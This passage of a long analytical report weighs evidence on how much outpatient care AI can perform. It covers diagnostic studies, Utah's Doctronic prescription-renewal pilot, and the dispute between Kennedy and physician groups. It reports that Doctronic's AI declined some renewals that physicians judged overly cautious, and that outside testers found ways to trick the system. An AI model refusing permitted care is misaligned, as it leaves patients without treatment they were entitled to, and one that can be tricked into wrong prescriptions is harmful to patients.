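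Microsoft's earlier comparison was less fair to the doctors. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that MAI-DxO solved up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the test used 304 cases and that the 21 American and British generalists, who worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, got 19.9% right. In the 2026 study, doctors with reference materials did almost twice as well, and the AI's lead on the journal's cases was 47 percentage points, down from about 65. On the typical cases, it was 33 points. The two studies may have used different cases, but the AI's lead, though still large, seems to shrink as the test gets closer to ordinary practice.

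The 2026 study is good evidence that AI can take a history, choose tests and name a diagnosis when someone else supplies the findings. In the sore throat visit described earlier, that covers asking the questions and reading the swab result, but not taking the swab or explaining the treatment. MAI-DxO's 80% accuracy is more than good enough if AI has to match a generalist, but not if it has to be right 90% of the time. The test cases, which generalists get wrong more than half the time, are harder than most of what a clinic sees, so AI would probably score higher on routine complaints. But much outpatient care is follow-up for conditions diagnosed years ago, and a test of diagnosis reveals little about that work.

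Nearly half of clinical AI studies rely on simulated scenarios, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The figure comes from the ARISE Network, a group at Stanford and Harvard, which reviewed more than 500 studies. The group actually counted studies that used exam-style questions, a narrower category, and found real clinical data in only 5% of all the studies reviewed. Exam questions leave out a good part of a doctor's work because they supply the relevant facts, which a doctor has to pick out.

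A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee safe advice either. Stanford HAI cites a benchmark called NOHARM, on which leading language models made 11.8 to 14.6 severely harmful recommendations per 100 cases. About three quarters of these were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. Patients without a doctor are least likely to notice this kind of error. Newer models may do better.

Brodeur and colleagues (2025; also summarized by Stanford HAI) used real records instead, giving OpenAI's o1-preview model 76 emergency department cases at three stages of care. Experts who didn't know the source of each diagnosis rated 67% to 83% of the model's answers as exact or very close, depending on the stage. The model beat two attending physicians at every stage, and AI companies have since released much stronger models. The result shows that AI can cope with untidy hospital records, but hospital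 staff had already examined the patients and asked many of the questions when they wrote those records.

### Real patients, with a clinician in charge

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by the cancer news service ecancer.

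This is strong evidence that AI can improve a common outpatient service, but the AI didn't complete any of the screenings. Staff still took each image, and at least one radiologist read it. Most of the saving came from dropping the second reading, which is standard in Sweden and much of Europe but not in the United States. An American clinic that copied the method might find more cancers, but it would have no second reading to drop. The 44% saving therefore can't go into an estimate of US outpatient care.

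Virtual urgent care visits are closer to something AI could complete, since nobody has to touch the patient. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations in AI-Assisted Virtual Urgent Care Visits* (Zeltzer et al., 2025) examined 461 visits to an online clinic of Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles. Software from K Health questioned each patient by chat and recommended what to do, and a physician then conducted the visit. Experts who later compared the two rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77% of visits and the physicians' in 67%. The sample covered only a few kinds of complaint, such as respiratory and urinary symptoms, and left out visits in which the software's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation. K Health funded the study.

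Doctronic, a company that offers a free AI health assistant and paid video visits with doctors, made a similar comparison with 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. It reported the results in its application to the state of Utah, which is included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The two therefore agreed on treatment in almost all of the roughly 95 visits where their diagnoses differed. That is plausible because many minor illnesses call for the same treatment, but it could also reflect a loose definition of agreement. Expert reviewers judged the AI superior in 36.1% of the mismatched cases. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study.

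Neither study can show how patients would have fared on the AI's advice alone, because a clinician treated all of them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied AI that did influence care, in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Some of the clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better. A tool like this reduces errors, but the clinician still handles every visit and may save no time, so it would add little to most estimates of how much care AI can perform.

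AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note, reduce clinicians' work. Stanford HAI describes them as the most widely adopted clinical AI of 2025. The reported savings vary widely, partly because health systems measure different things. Sharp HealthCare in San Diego reported an 83% drop in the effort of writing notes, while MaineHealth reported a 23% drop in the time spent on them. In a study at Stanford Health Care, 48 physicians reported saving a median of 20 minutes per half day in clinic. That is 40 minutes over a full day, or about 9% of the seven and a half hours a family doctor spends with patients. If McKinsey's figure is a share of clinicians' time, scribes alone would account for a little over half of its 16% lower end.

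### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further than any of these studies. In October 2025 its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its professional licensing division signed a 12-month agreement that lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions, at first with a physician approving each one. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement, a renewal goes as follows:

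1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. Doctronic looks up the patient's latest prescription in Surescripts, a national network for prescription data. If it finds a newer one with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
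4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, recent illness and other medicines. It also asks whether the patient has had the necessary blood tests.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines. If they support a renewal, it sends a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. If they don't, or the case is complicated, it refers the patient to a physician.

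The list of about 190 drugs includes contraceptives and pills for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding. It excludes controlled substances and injections, and the AI can't start a drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists know which prescriptions come from the AI and can send them back for review.

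Doctronic can renew a prescription without access to the patient's medical record, so it depends heavily on what the patient reports. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined this issue in its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026). Doctronic notes in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions with no clinical interaction, so the AI's interview may be more thorough than what it replaces. But a patient who forgets an abnormal blood test could still get a renewal that a doctor with the record would refuse.

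#### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the program's first five months, when a physician still reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals, so the second physician agreed with the AI in about two thirds of the cases they reviewed. When the AI declined to renew, physicians agreed 69% of the time and otherwise called it overly cautious.

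At those rates, the AI would approve 720 of every 1,000 requests, including about 22 that neither physician would have accepted on the information the AI had gathered. It would turn away 280, about 87 of them unnecessarily. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would raise the share of renewals the AI performs, and possibly the number of bad ones.

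In the hypothetical clinic where 20 of the 100 contacts are renewals, an AI that approved 72% of the renewals would handle about 14% of all contacts but save only about 3% of clinicians' time. The 14% would be lower if any of the drugs were not on the list.

The sample was small, the results measured agreement with doctors rather than patients' health, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities that someone trying to trick the system could exploit, but the office concluded that existing safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

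Under Utah's original plan, physicians would have approved renewals in advance for only the first 250 patients, little more than one for each drug on the list. Rare harms would be hard to detect at this scale. Even if 250 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the standard statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 supervised prescriptions and the office's approval before the AI can renew drugs in that group on its own. The state has also removed butalbital, which treats headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, from the list.

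Accounts of the next phase differ. The signed agreement requires physicians to review, after the fact, every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an analysis by the law firm Dinsmore, describe a 10% sample from the second phase on. With a 10% sample, nine out of ten bad renewals would go unreviewed unless a patient or pharmacist complained.

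#### Who is responsible

A licensed physician's name appears on every prescription. Doctronic must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself, and patients keep their right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for the professionals involved are "untouched". But in the agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. A patient harmed by a bad renewal could therefore sue, but the division would normally take no action against the named doctor for relying on the AI.

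The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterward and called for the program's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot included substantive safeguards and promised to involve the board more in future. The two have since set up a joint working group. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum*, calls the safeguards meaningful but also points to limited evidence before the launch and unresolved questions of accountability, as TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* notes. The limited evidence matters less while a physician approves each renewal, but it becomes a serious objection when the AI starts to send prescriptions on its own, because 91% agreement leaves many decisions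 that a physician may need to correct.

#### Later programs

Other companies have since entered the Utah program, some with stricter conditions.

| Company | Care | Review at the start | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 drugs | One physician approves each renewal | Benchmarks and state approval, after 250 prescriptions per drug group |
| Legion Health | Renewals of some psychiatric drugs | One clinician reviews each of the first 250 requests | More than 98% |
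| Nolla Health | First prescriptions for mild acne | Two physicians approve each prescription | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops |

Legion's AI passes only if its reviewers disagree with it on no more than four of the first 250 requests. Doctronic's AI would have failed that test based on its first five months of results, even if a second physician's approval counted as agreement.

Nolla is a bigger step than either renewal program because its AI has to identify the condition and choose the first treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported on October 5 that the service would start at $4.99 a month. It can prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, and it must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. These rules partly address the problem of recognizing a routine case in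 advance, but they also reduce the share of care that AI performs. The age limit alone excludes most teenagers, the group in which acne is most common.

Utah added three AI pilots at the same time, for initial prescriptions, prescription refills, and pelvic floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) reports that all three could eventually provide care without human review. Two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the experiment, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (October 9, 2026).

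### Earlier autonomous AI

Before Utah's program, AI had already worked alone in American clinics on narrower tasks. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) tested software that looks for diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. In 2018, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it to give a result without a specialist reading the images. Clinic staff still take the photographs, and a patient with a positive result still needs to see an eye doctor.

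In 2023, Nayak and colleagues published a small randomized trial of AI insulin dosing, *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*. For eight weeks, half of the 32 participants reported their blood sugar from home to a voice assistant, which adjusted their dose according to a clinician's protocol. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while the group with standard care typically hadn't reached it when the trial ended. The assistant took over a tedious part of diabetes care, but it followed fixed rules, and a trial of 32 people is far too small to detect rare dosing accidents. Today's AI can converse far more flexibly, which also makes its behavior harder to test in advance.

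### Why use lags behind ability

AI often can't legally do work it is able to do. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, but a state can't waive federal law, so the program depends partly on the FDA, which has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic has also talked to regulators in Arizona, and its other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that Texas and Wyoming have similar programs for regulatory relief. Where no such waiver exists, the same software can't legally send a renewal to a pharmacy by itself.

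Device regulation is a second hurdle, though many products have cleared it. Stanford HAI counted 1,357 AI medical devices authorized by the FDA as of December 2025, 77% of them for radiology. The usual route requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but does not require a new clinical trial. Of the authorized devices that had clinical studies, only 2.4% had data from randomized trials. The number of authorized devices is therefore weak evidence of what AI can do for patients. It is also weak evidence of how much AI is used, since hospitals still have to decide whether a device is worth its price.

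Payment is even less settled. Doctronic charges patients $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore, and $39 for a video visit with a doctor. Insurance hardly matters at $4, but it would matter a great deal for longer or more complicated care. In slides for Utah's medical board, Zach Boyd, the director of the state's AI office, listed reimbursement, liability and unlicensed practice among the issues that people in healthcare had asked the office to examine. A clinic that earns its income from visits has little reason to let software handle them if insurers won't pay for the software's work. The retinal screening software is an exception because it has its own billing code.

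A doctor who is liable for the AI's decisions has good reason to check them, and checking uses up some of the time the AI saves. In the research that Stanford HAI reviewed, patients tended to accept AI as an assistant but not as an independent decision-maker, particularly when the stakes were high.

American clinicians mostly use AI that helps them do their own work. AI scribes had been adopted by 63% of the hospitals that use Epic's records system, and Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, had deployed one in 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. OpenEvidence, a search tool for medical research, reports that 40% of US physicians use it. These tools fit existing licensing and payment rules because a clinician still conducts the visit, signs the note and sends the bill, so they can spread quickly without AI completing any visits.

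Oura plans to buy Counsel Health and try a different model, in which patients come to AI-based primary care through the ring they already wear. The ring's readings could give the AI information that an ordinary chat lacks. But owning a primary care company doesn't give Oura's AI the right to prescribe.

### Care with direct evidence of autonomous performance

The clearest evidence is for screening people with diabetes for eye disease. Software alone produces the result, and a sizable trial in ordinary clinics measured its accuracy. A randomized trial also supports using AI to adjust insulin, but the trial was tiny and a clinician wrote the rules. The evidence nearly shows that AI can renew prescriptions for stable patients. The AI does the whole job up to the final approval, but all of Doctronic's five-month results come from cases that a physician also reviewed. There is less evidence for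 mild acne and pelvic floor therapy, since their pilots won approval only in October 2026.

AI's recommendations have matched or beaten doctors' in selected visits for minor illnesses that a doctor can treat by video, such as urinary infections, but a doctor treated the patients. For new symptoms that could be serious, the evidence comes mostly from simulated cases and old records. No comparable test has had AI alone manage several chronic diseases at once over many months, although such care takes up much of primary care. Physical examinations, vaccinations and minor surgery have to be done by hand, so a language model can at most advise the person doing them.

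## How the figure was used in the dispute between Kennedy and physician groups

There is no evidence that Kennedy or the physician groups cited McKinsey's figure. The connection comes from Landi, who reported the figure and the dispute in the same article. Their appearing together does not make the figure support for Kennedy or the doctors' objections a reason to reject it.

### Kennedy's remark

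Kennedy spoke on stage with Vice President JD Vance on September 29, 2026, at a Washington summit of Make America Healthy Again (MAHA), the political movement Kennedy leads. Defend Public Health's *Whopper of the Week* (2026) quotes him as saying that a patient may have a thousand-page medical record and only six minutes with a doctor, who can't review it in that time, while AI can. He then said that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He also said that his department wants Americans to have their full medical record on their phones and to use AI to make sense of it.

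Kennedy's point about reading speed is hard to dispute. Reading a thousand pages in six minutes allows about a third of a second per page, and even the 30-minute visit that McKinsey Health Institute assumes allows less than two seconds. But a doctor rarely needs every page, and AI can summarize the record, which is roughly what Epic's new tool is for. Kennedy's example therefore supports giving doctors AI at least as well as it supports using AI to check them.

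Kennedy also had a political purpose. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder reported for CBS News that Kennedy said AI could "free us from medical tyranny" and that officials who tell people to defer to experts would never dominate them again. He said AI may disagree when somebody says that a vaccine prevents infection or that people need it to protect their grandmother.

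The same day, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as answering only from official government sources. Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. Gounder, a physician, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and got both right and wrong answers. However accurate it becomes, a chatbot that relies only on government sources can't give patients an independent check on government officials.

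In *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the summit's sponsors, who paid up to $300,000 and in many cases got speaking slots alongside senior health officials. Robert Malone, a vaccine researcher who recently served on a federal vaccine panel under Kennedy, called the arrangement "classic pay-to-play". Medicare officials have also been talking to several medical chatbot companies, including the one behind Utah's prescription renewals, so the government's view of AI could affect who gets paid. These ties are a reason to look for better evidence for Kennedy's claim than speeches at the summit, though they don't make the claim false.

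Kennedy had praised medical AI before. In March 2025, Johnivan (2025) reported his claim about its quality of care in *RFK Says AI Nurses Are 'As Good as Any Doctor'*. His 2026 remark, taken literally, is easier to defend because it is about information.

### The physician groups' reply

Six organizations replied in a joint statement on September 30: the American Academy of Family Physicians, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, the American College of Physicians (ACP, which represents internists), the American College of Surgeons and the American Medical Association (AMA). ACP published it as *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026).

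*Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that the groups' statement named no one. The groups objected to claims that AI is inherently better informed than physicians, and to suggestions that physicians can't be trusted to make decisions without consulting it. They wrote that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". The claims they objected to closely match what Kennedy and OpenAI's representatives had said the day before.

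The groups wrote that AI has "tremendous potential to provide new tools and insights", and that patient safety, physicians' expertise and "the humanity of clinical practice" must guide its use. In the passages that Littrell quotes, they argue for physicians on the grounds that physicians draw on years of training, ask questions, understand each patient's needs and take responsibility for the care they provide. AI can now do some of this, such as asking questions, but taking responsibility depends more on law and professional rules than on ability.

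The word "inherently" also matters because someone could accept that AI beat doctors in Microsoft's diagnostic tests and still agree with the groups. A good score on one kind of case doesn't mean AI is better informed about every patient.

### Later exchanges

The sharpest criticism of Kennedy came from Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania who is more optimistic about autonomous AI than the six groups are. He told Perrone that Kennedy "obviously doesn't understand how AI works". He argued that AI aggregates the medical literature and case studies, so a patient who consults it gets medical expertise, not an alternative to it. Robert Wachter, an expert on medical technology at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed with Kennedy that AI will give patients more insight into their health, but expected it to reinforce medical professionals'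 advice rather than contrarian views.

This objection is strong against Kennedy's hope that AI will undermine official expertise, but weaker against his claim about second opinions. A chatbot trained on the same literature as a patient's doctor can still flag a drug interaction the doctor missed, just as a second doctor from the same medical school can.

Emily Hilliard, a spokesperson for Kennedy's department, replied that Emanuel was describing "one narrow use" of AI. She said Kennedy wants people to use AI to understand their health data, compare it with the evidence "and make better decisions with their doctors", and that AI would give doctors more time for patients. The physician groups could accept nearly all of that, since Hilliard was describing AI-assisted care. The remaining disagreement was mostly about whether patients should see AI as helping their doctor or as protecting them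 from their doctor.

On October 15, Defend Public Health, an advocacy group, objected that "information is only one element of care" and that patients want providers they know and trust. It also cited a 2026 survey in which more than 70% of doctors considered the accuracy and reliability of AI's output an obstacle to clinical use. But the group's headline, that Kennedy wants people to see a chatbot instead of their doctor, goes too far, because a second opinion normally comes after a first one. The executive who talked about "self-driving doctors" at the HLTH conference in November, as Pifer Parduhn reported, was proposing something much more radical than Kennedy had.

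### The malpractice claim

Kennedy also described a meeting with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. By Kennedy's account, Altman believes that doctors now commit malpractice if they make a diagnosis or write a prescription "without at least checking AI". Littrell reports that Felipe Millon, who leads OpenAI's government sales, made a similar claim earlier at the summit: "It is medical malpractice not to get a second opinion from AI today."

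This is very doubtful as a description of current law. Malpractice generally means harming a patient by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor would do in the same situation. In an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 81% said they used AI professionally, more than twice the share in 2023. But that figure includes doctors who use it only to draft notes or look up research, so the survey doesn't show that competent doctors routinely check each diagnosis with AI.

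Doctors may run a greater legal risk by following AI than by ignoring it. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said in February that if a doctor follows an AI recommendation that departs from the standard of care and the patient does badly, the doctor has by definition violated that standard. If the patient does well, nobody sues, so the doctor gets no legal credit when the AI is right but may be liable when it is wrong. Anderson expects AI to become the standard of care eventually, though at different times in different places, so Altman and Millon could still turn out to be right.

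### Who cited McKinsey

Kennedy's quoted remarks do not mention McKinsey or give a percentage. His argument was about long records and short visits. McKinsey published its report the same week, but the exact day is unknown, so the figure may not have been public when he spoke.

The six groups also don't mention McKinsey in the quoted parts of their statement, and they didn't need its estimate to object to Kennedy and OpenAI.

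Landi put Kennedy's remark and McKinsey's estimate in the summary lines of one article, which makes sense for a news story about AI in medicine. The pairing doesn't show that Kennedy relied on McKinsey, that McKinsey supported Kennedy, or that the physician groups were disputing the estimate.

### From 16–22% to "better informed than any doctor"

Someone who wanted to use the figure on Kennedy's behalf might argue as follows:

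1. AI can already perform 16% to 22% of outpatient care.
2. It performs that care as well as doctors do.
3. Its advice is therefore better than a doctor's.

If McKinsey counted tasks or working time, much of the 16–22% could be drafting notes, summarizing records and handling messages. Software could do that work perfectly and save doctors time without giving any patient a second opinion, so the estimate, even if accurate, may not measure AI's ability to give advice at all.

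McKinsey's standard of quality is unknown, so its estimate doesn't establish whether AI performs its share of care as well as doctors. If McKinsey counted only care in which AI matches a typical doctor, that claim is true by definition. If it counted care that AI can do acceptably, some of the 16–22% could be worse than what patients get now. Matching a typical doctor is also a much weaker claim than beating "any doctor in the country". Microsoft's studies compared AI with generalists, but a patient with a rare blood cancer would want to know how it compares with a specialist in that cancer.

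The conclusion then applies a claim about part of outpatient care to all of it, but demand for second opinions varies by type of visit. People rarely want one on a prescription renewal. Suppose that AI can complete 200 of a clinic's 1,000 visits, all of them simple, and that 1% of those patients want a second opinion, compared with 10% of the other 800. Then 82 patients want one, but AI could have completed the visits of only two of them, so the estimate would be almost irrelevant to the patients Kennedy was talking about.

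The figure isn't evidence against Kennedy either, because giving an opinion on care is often easier than performing it. AI can't perform a knee replacement, but it can read the scans and the surgeon's notes and suggest that the patient try physiotherapy first. Even if AI can't perform 80% of outpatient care, it could still give useful opinions on most of it.

Good judgment also takes more than knowledge. AI may know every trial relevant to an 84-year-old man with a slow-growing prostate cancer, but whether treatment is worthwhile depends partly on how he weighs a small chance of living longer against the side effects. A good doctor would ask him. AI can ask him too, so it may be capable of good judgment, but researchers have to test that separately from knowledge. The comparison at Cedars-Sinai tested judgment for a few minor complaints, and experts rated the AI's recommendations slightly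 better on average than the physicians'.

Perrone reports that when researchers watched patients use AI in real time, the patients often gave it too little information for a correct diagnosis, and chatbots often mixed good advice with bad. Kennedy's comparison assumes that the AI has the full record, but a patient who types two sentences about a headache may give it less information than a doctor has in a six-minute visit.

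Good evidence supports a more modest claim, that AI with a patient's full record can often give a useful second opinion on a diagnosis, and sometimes a better one than a generalist's. That evidence comes from tests of AI on diagnosis, and McKinsey's percentage does not add to it.

### AMA and ACP policy

The AMA and the ACP had already said that AI should assist physicians rather than replace them, and both prefer the term "augmented intelligence" for that role.

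The ACP's policy is more specific about decisions. The ACP recommends limiting AI to "a supportive role in clinical decision-making" (Medical Xpress, 2024), and its position statement adds that AI "should complement and not supplant" the decision making of physicians and other clinicians. Under this policy, a chatbot could suggest a diagnosis to a doctor but couldn't renew a prescription without a doctor's approval, even if it made fewer mistakes than doctors.

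In a press release on AI and the title of doctor, the AMA draws "a clear line" between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine. It has also published a piece headlined "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". It has called for clear accountability when clinical AI causes harm, and for the FDA to regulate generative AI according to risk.

In August 2026 the AMA published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society, a nonprofit that promotes digital health. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes the framework's introduction, which says that individual tasks will change with technology but that "the physician's enduring responsibilities remain remarkably stable". These responsibilities include human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology. Payerchin's *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026) counts five.

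John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that for now "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone would want a language model to treat them for chest pain in an emergency room. Most people probably wouldn't, since a mistake there can kill within hours. Kennedy also chose an extreme example, a record too long for any doctor to read. Neither example has much to do with renewing a blood pressure prescription for another three months.

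The AMA's licensing policy would also allow more automation than Whyte's remark would. In Utah the AI has no license, and a licensed physician is the named prescriber. That would satisfy a rule that only people can be licensed as physicians, but once the AI starts renewing prescriptions on its own, no physician will be in the loop before the patient gets the drug.

Other leaders stress the relationship with the patient. In the Washington Examiner's *Will AI destroy or enhance healthcare?*, ACP president Jan Carney says the relationship between patient and physician is "not simply between an individual and a computer", and the head of the family physicians' academy hopes it will remain one-to-one "forever". For a patient with several chronic illnesses, a doctor who has known them for ten years may well be worth more than a slightly better diagnosis, though someone with a mild rash may only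 want a cream to treat it.

Physicians also have an interest in the outcome, because software that completes visits could reduce their income. Whyte said in January that AI without physician input posed serious risks "to patients and physicians alike", according to an AMA (2026) roundup of press coverage.

### Does physicians' judgment disprove the figure?

Supporters of the six groups might argue the opposite, that AI can't perform 16% to 22% of outpatient care because physicians' judgment is irreplaceable. The groups themselves didn't argue this in the passages that Littrell quotes.

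The claim that a doctor's judgment is indispensable fails if it is meant to cover all care. Judgment can be indispensable when a patient has chest pain but add very little when software checks that a patient's dose hasn't changed. Even at the top of McKinsey's range, AI could not perform 78% of outpatient care, and that share could include the cases that need a doctor.

A better version of this objection is that simple cases are hard to recognize in advance. If only a clinician can recognize them, 16–22% is probably too high for the share of visits that AI can complete alone. The objection is weak if the figure measures a share of time or tasks.

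Much of the physician groups' position concerns what AI should do, which McKinsey's estimate of technical potential does not measure. A rule requiring a physician to approve every prescription, for example, would lower adoption without changing technical potential.

| Position | Compatible with 16–22%? |
|---|---|
| AI is not inherently better informed than physicians | Yes, whatever the figure counts |
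| AI should assist, and a physician should decide | Yes, though some of the potential would go unused if the figure counts care that AI can complete alone |
| AI can't safely complete any visit without a clinician | Only if the figure is a share of time, tasks or other assisted work |
| AI can't do any part of a physician's work | No |

The joint statement takes the first position, and AMA and ACP policy is close to the second. Both positions could hold even if McKinsey's estimate is correct. The last position would be hard to reconcile with the AMA's own survey, in which most physicians said they already use AI.

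### Emanuel's case for AI without a doctor

Emanuel's challenge to the AMA and the ACP is more serious than Kennedy's because it is about whether a doctor's supervision improves care. He and Abe Baker-Butler made the challenge in *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*, an op-ed published in STAT News on September 9, 2026. They had set out the case in August in an essay in *JAMA*, the AMA's medical journal, written with the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, chief executive of the AI healthcare company Curai Health.

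Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes the *JAMA* essay, which argues that language models already surpass physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. In a study of 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated the history-taking of Google's AMIE favorably in 85% of cases, compared with 50% for the doctors tested against it. In another study, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. Even if o3 had solved all 75 cases that the internists didn't see, it would have solved half of the rest.

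Emanuel and his co-authors argue that adding a doctor often doesn't improve on AI that already outperforms doctors. If it did, doctors would still be needed even where AI is better. They cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, which found that combining people and AI improved results where people were better than AI but worsened them where AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone.

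Some arithmetic shows how a doctor's review can do harm. Suppose AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. The reviewing doctor corrects four of the ten mistakes but also overturns six of the 90 right answers, and the total falls to 88. In general, if *p* is the share of cases AI gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the doctor corrects and *w* the share of its right answers that the doctor overturns, then:

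**accuracy after review = p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c**

A doctor's review improves accuracy only if *c*/*w* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the AI is right, *c* is the chance that the doctor overturns a wrong answer, and *w* is the chance that the doctor overturns a right one. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the doctor has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. When it is right 98% of the time, the doctor has to be more than 49 times as likely.

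Emanuel and his co-authors give two reasons why doctors may fail this test. People tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose skill and would then catch fewer of its mistakes. Studies have found this loss of skill among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. Utah's early results loosely fit the concern about overriding. When the first physician didn't approve a renewal that the AI had recommended, a second physician agreed with the AI's recommendation about two thirds of the time.

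However, the calculation treats all mistakes as equal. If one of the four mistakes the doctor corrects is a missed heart attack, and the six correct answers the doctor overturns lead only to unnecessary blood tests, patients are better off with the review even though it lowers accuracy. A clinic could also have doctors check only cases where the AI is unsure or the stakes are high, since they are more likely to help there. This is the best defense of physician review, but it supports review for some care rather than all of it.

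The essay compares medicine to chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and, by 2017, computers alone were beating the best teams of people and computers. But unlike a chess program, which has complete information about the board, an AI in a clinic has to rely on what the patient chooses to mention.

Littrell reports that Whyte criticized the *JAMA* essay in *Wired* because some of the studies it relied on were simulations rather than blinded experiments. Whyte said the AMA sees potential in the tools only within a care plan that a physician governs. Emanuel and his co-authors largely concede the point about simulations. They say that most of their evidence is simulated, that a few recent studies found physicians did as well as AI or better, for instance with atypical cases, and that AI can still behave unpredictably when testers try to trick it. They also exclude surgery and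 other physical procedures. Two of the four have money at stake, since Neal Khosla runs Curai and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

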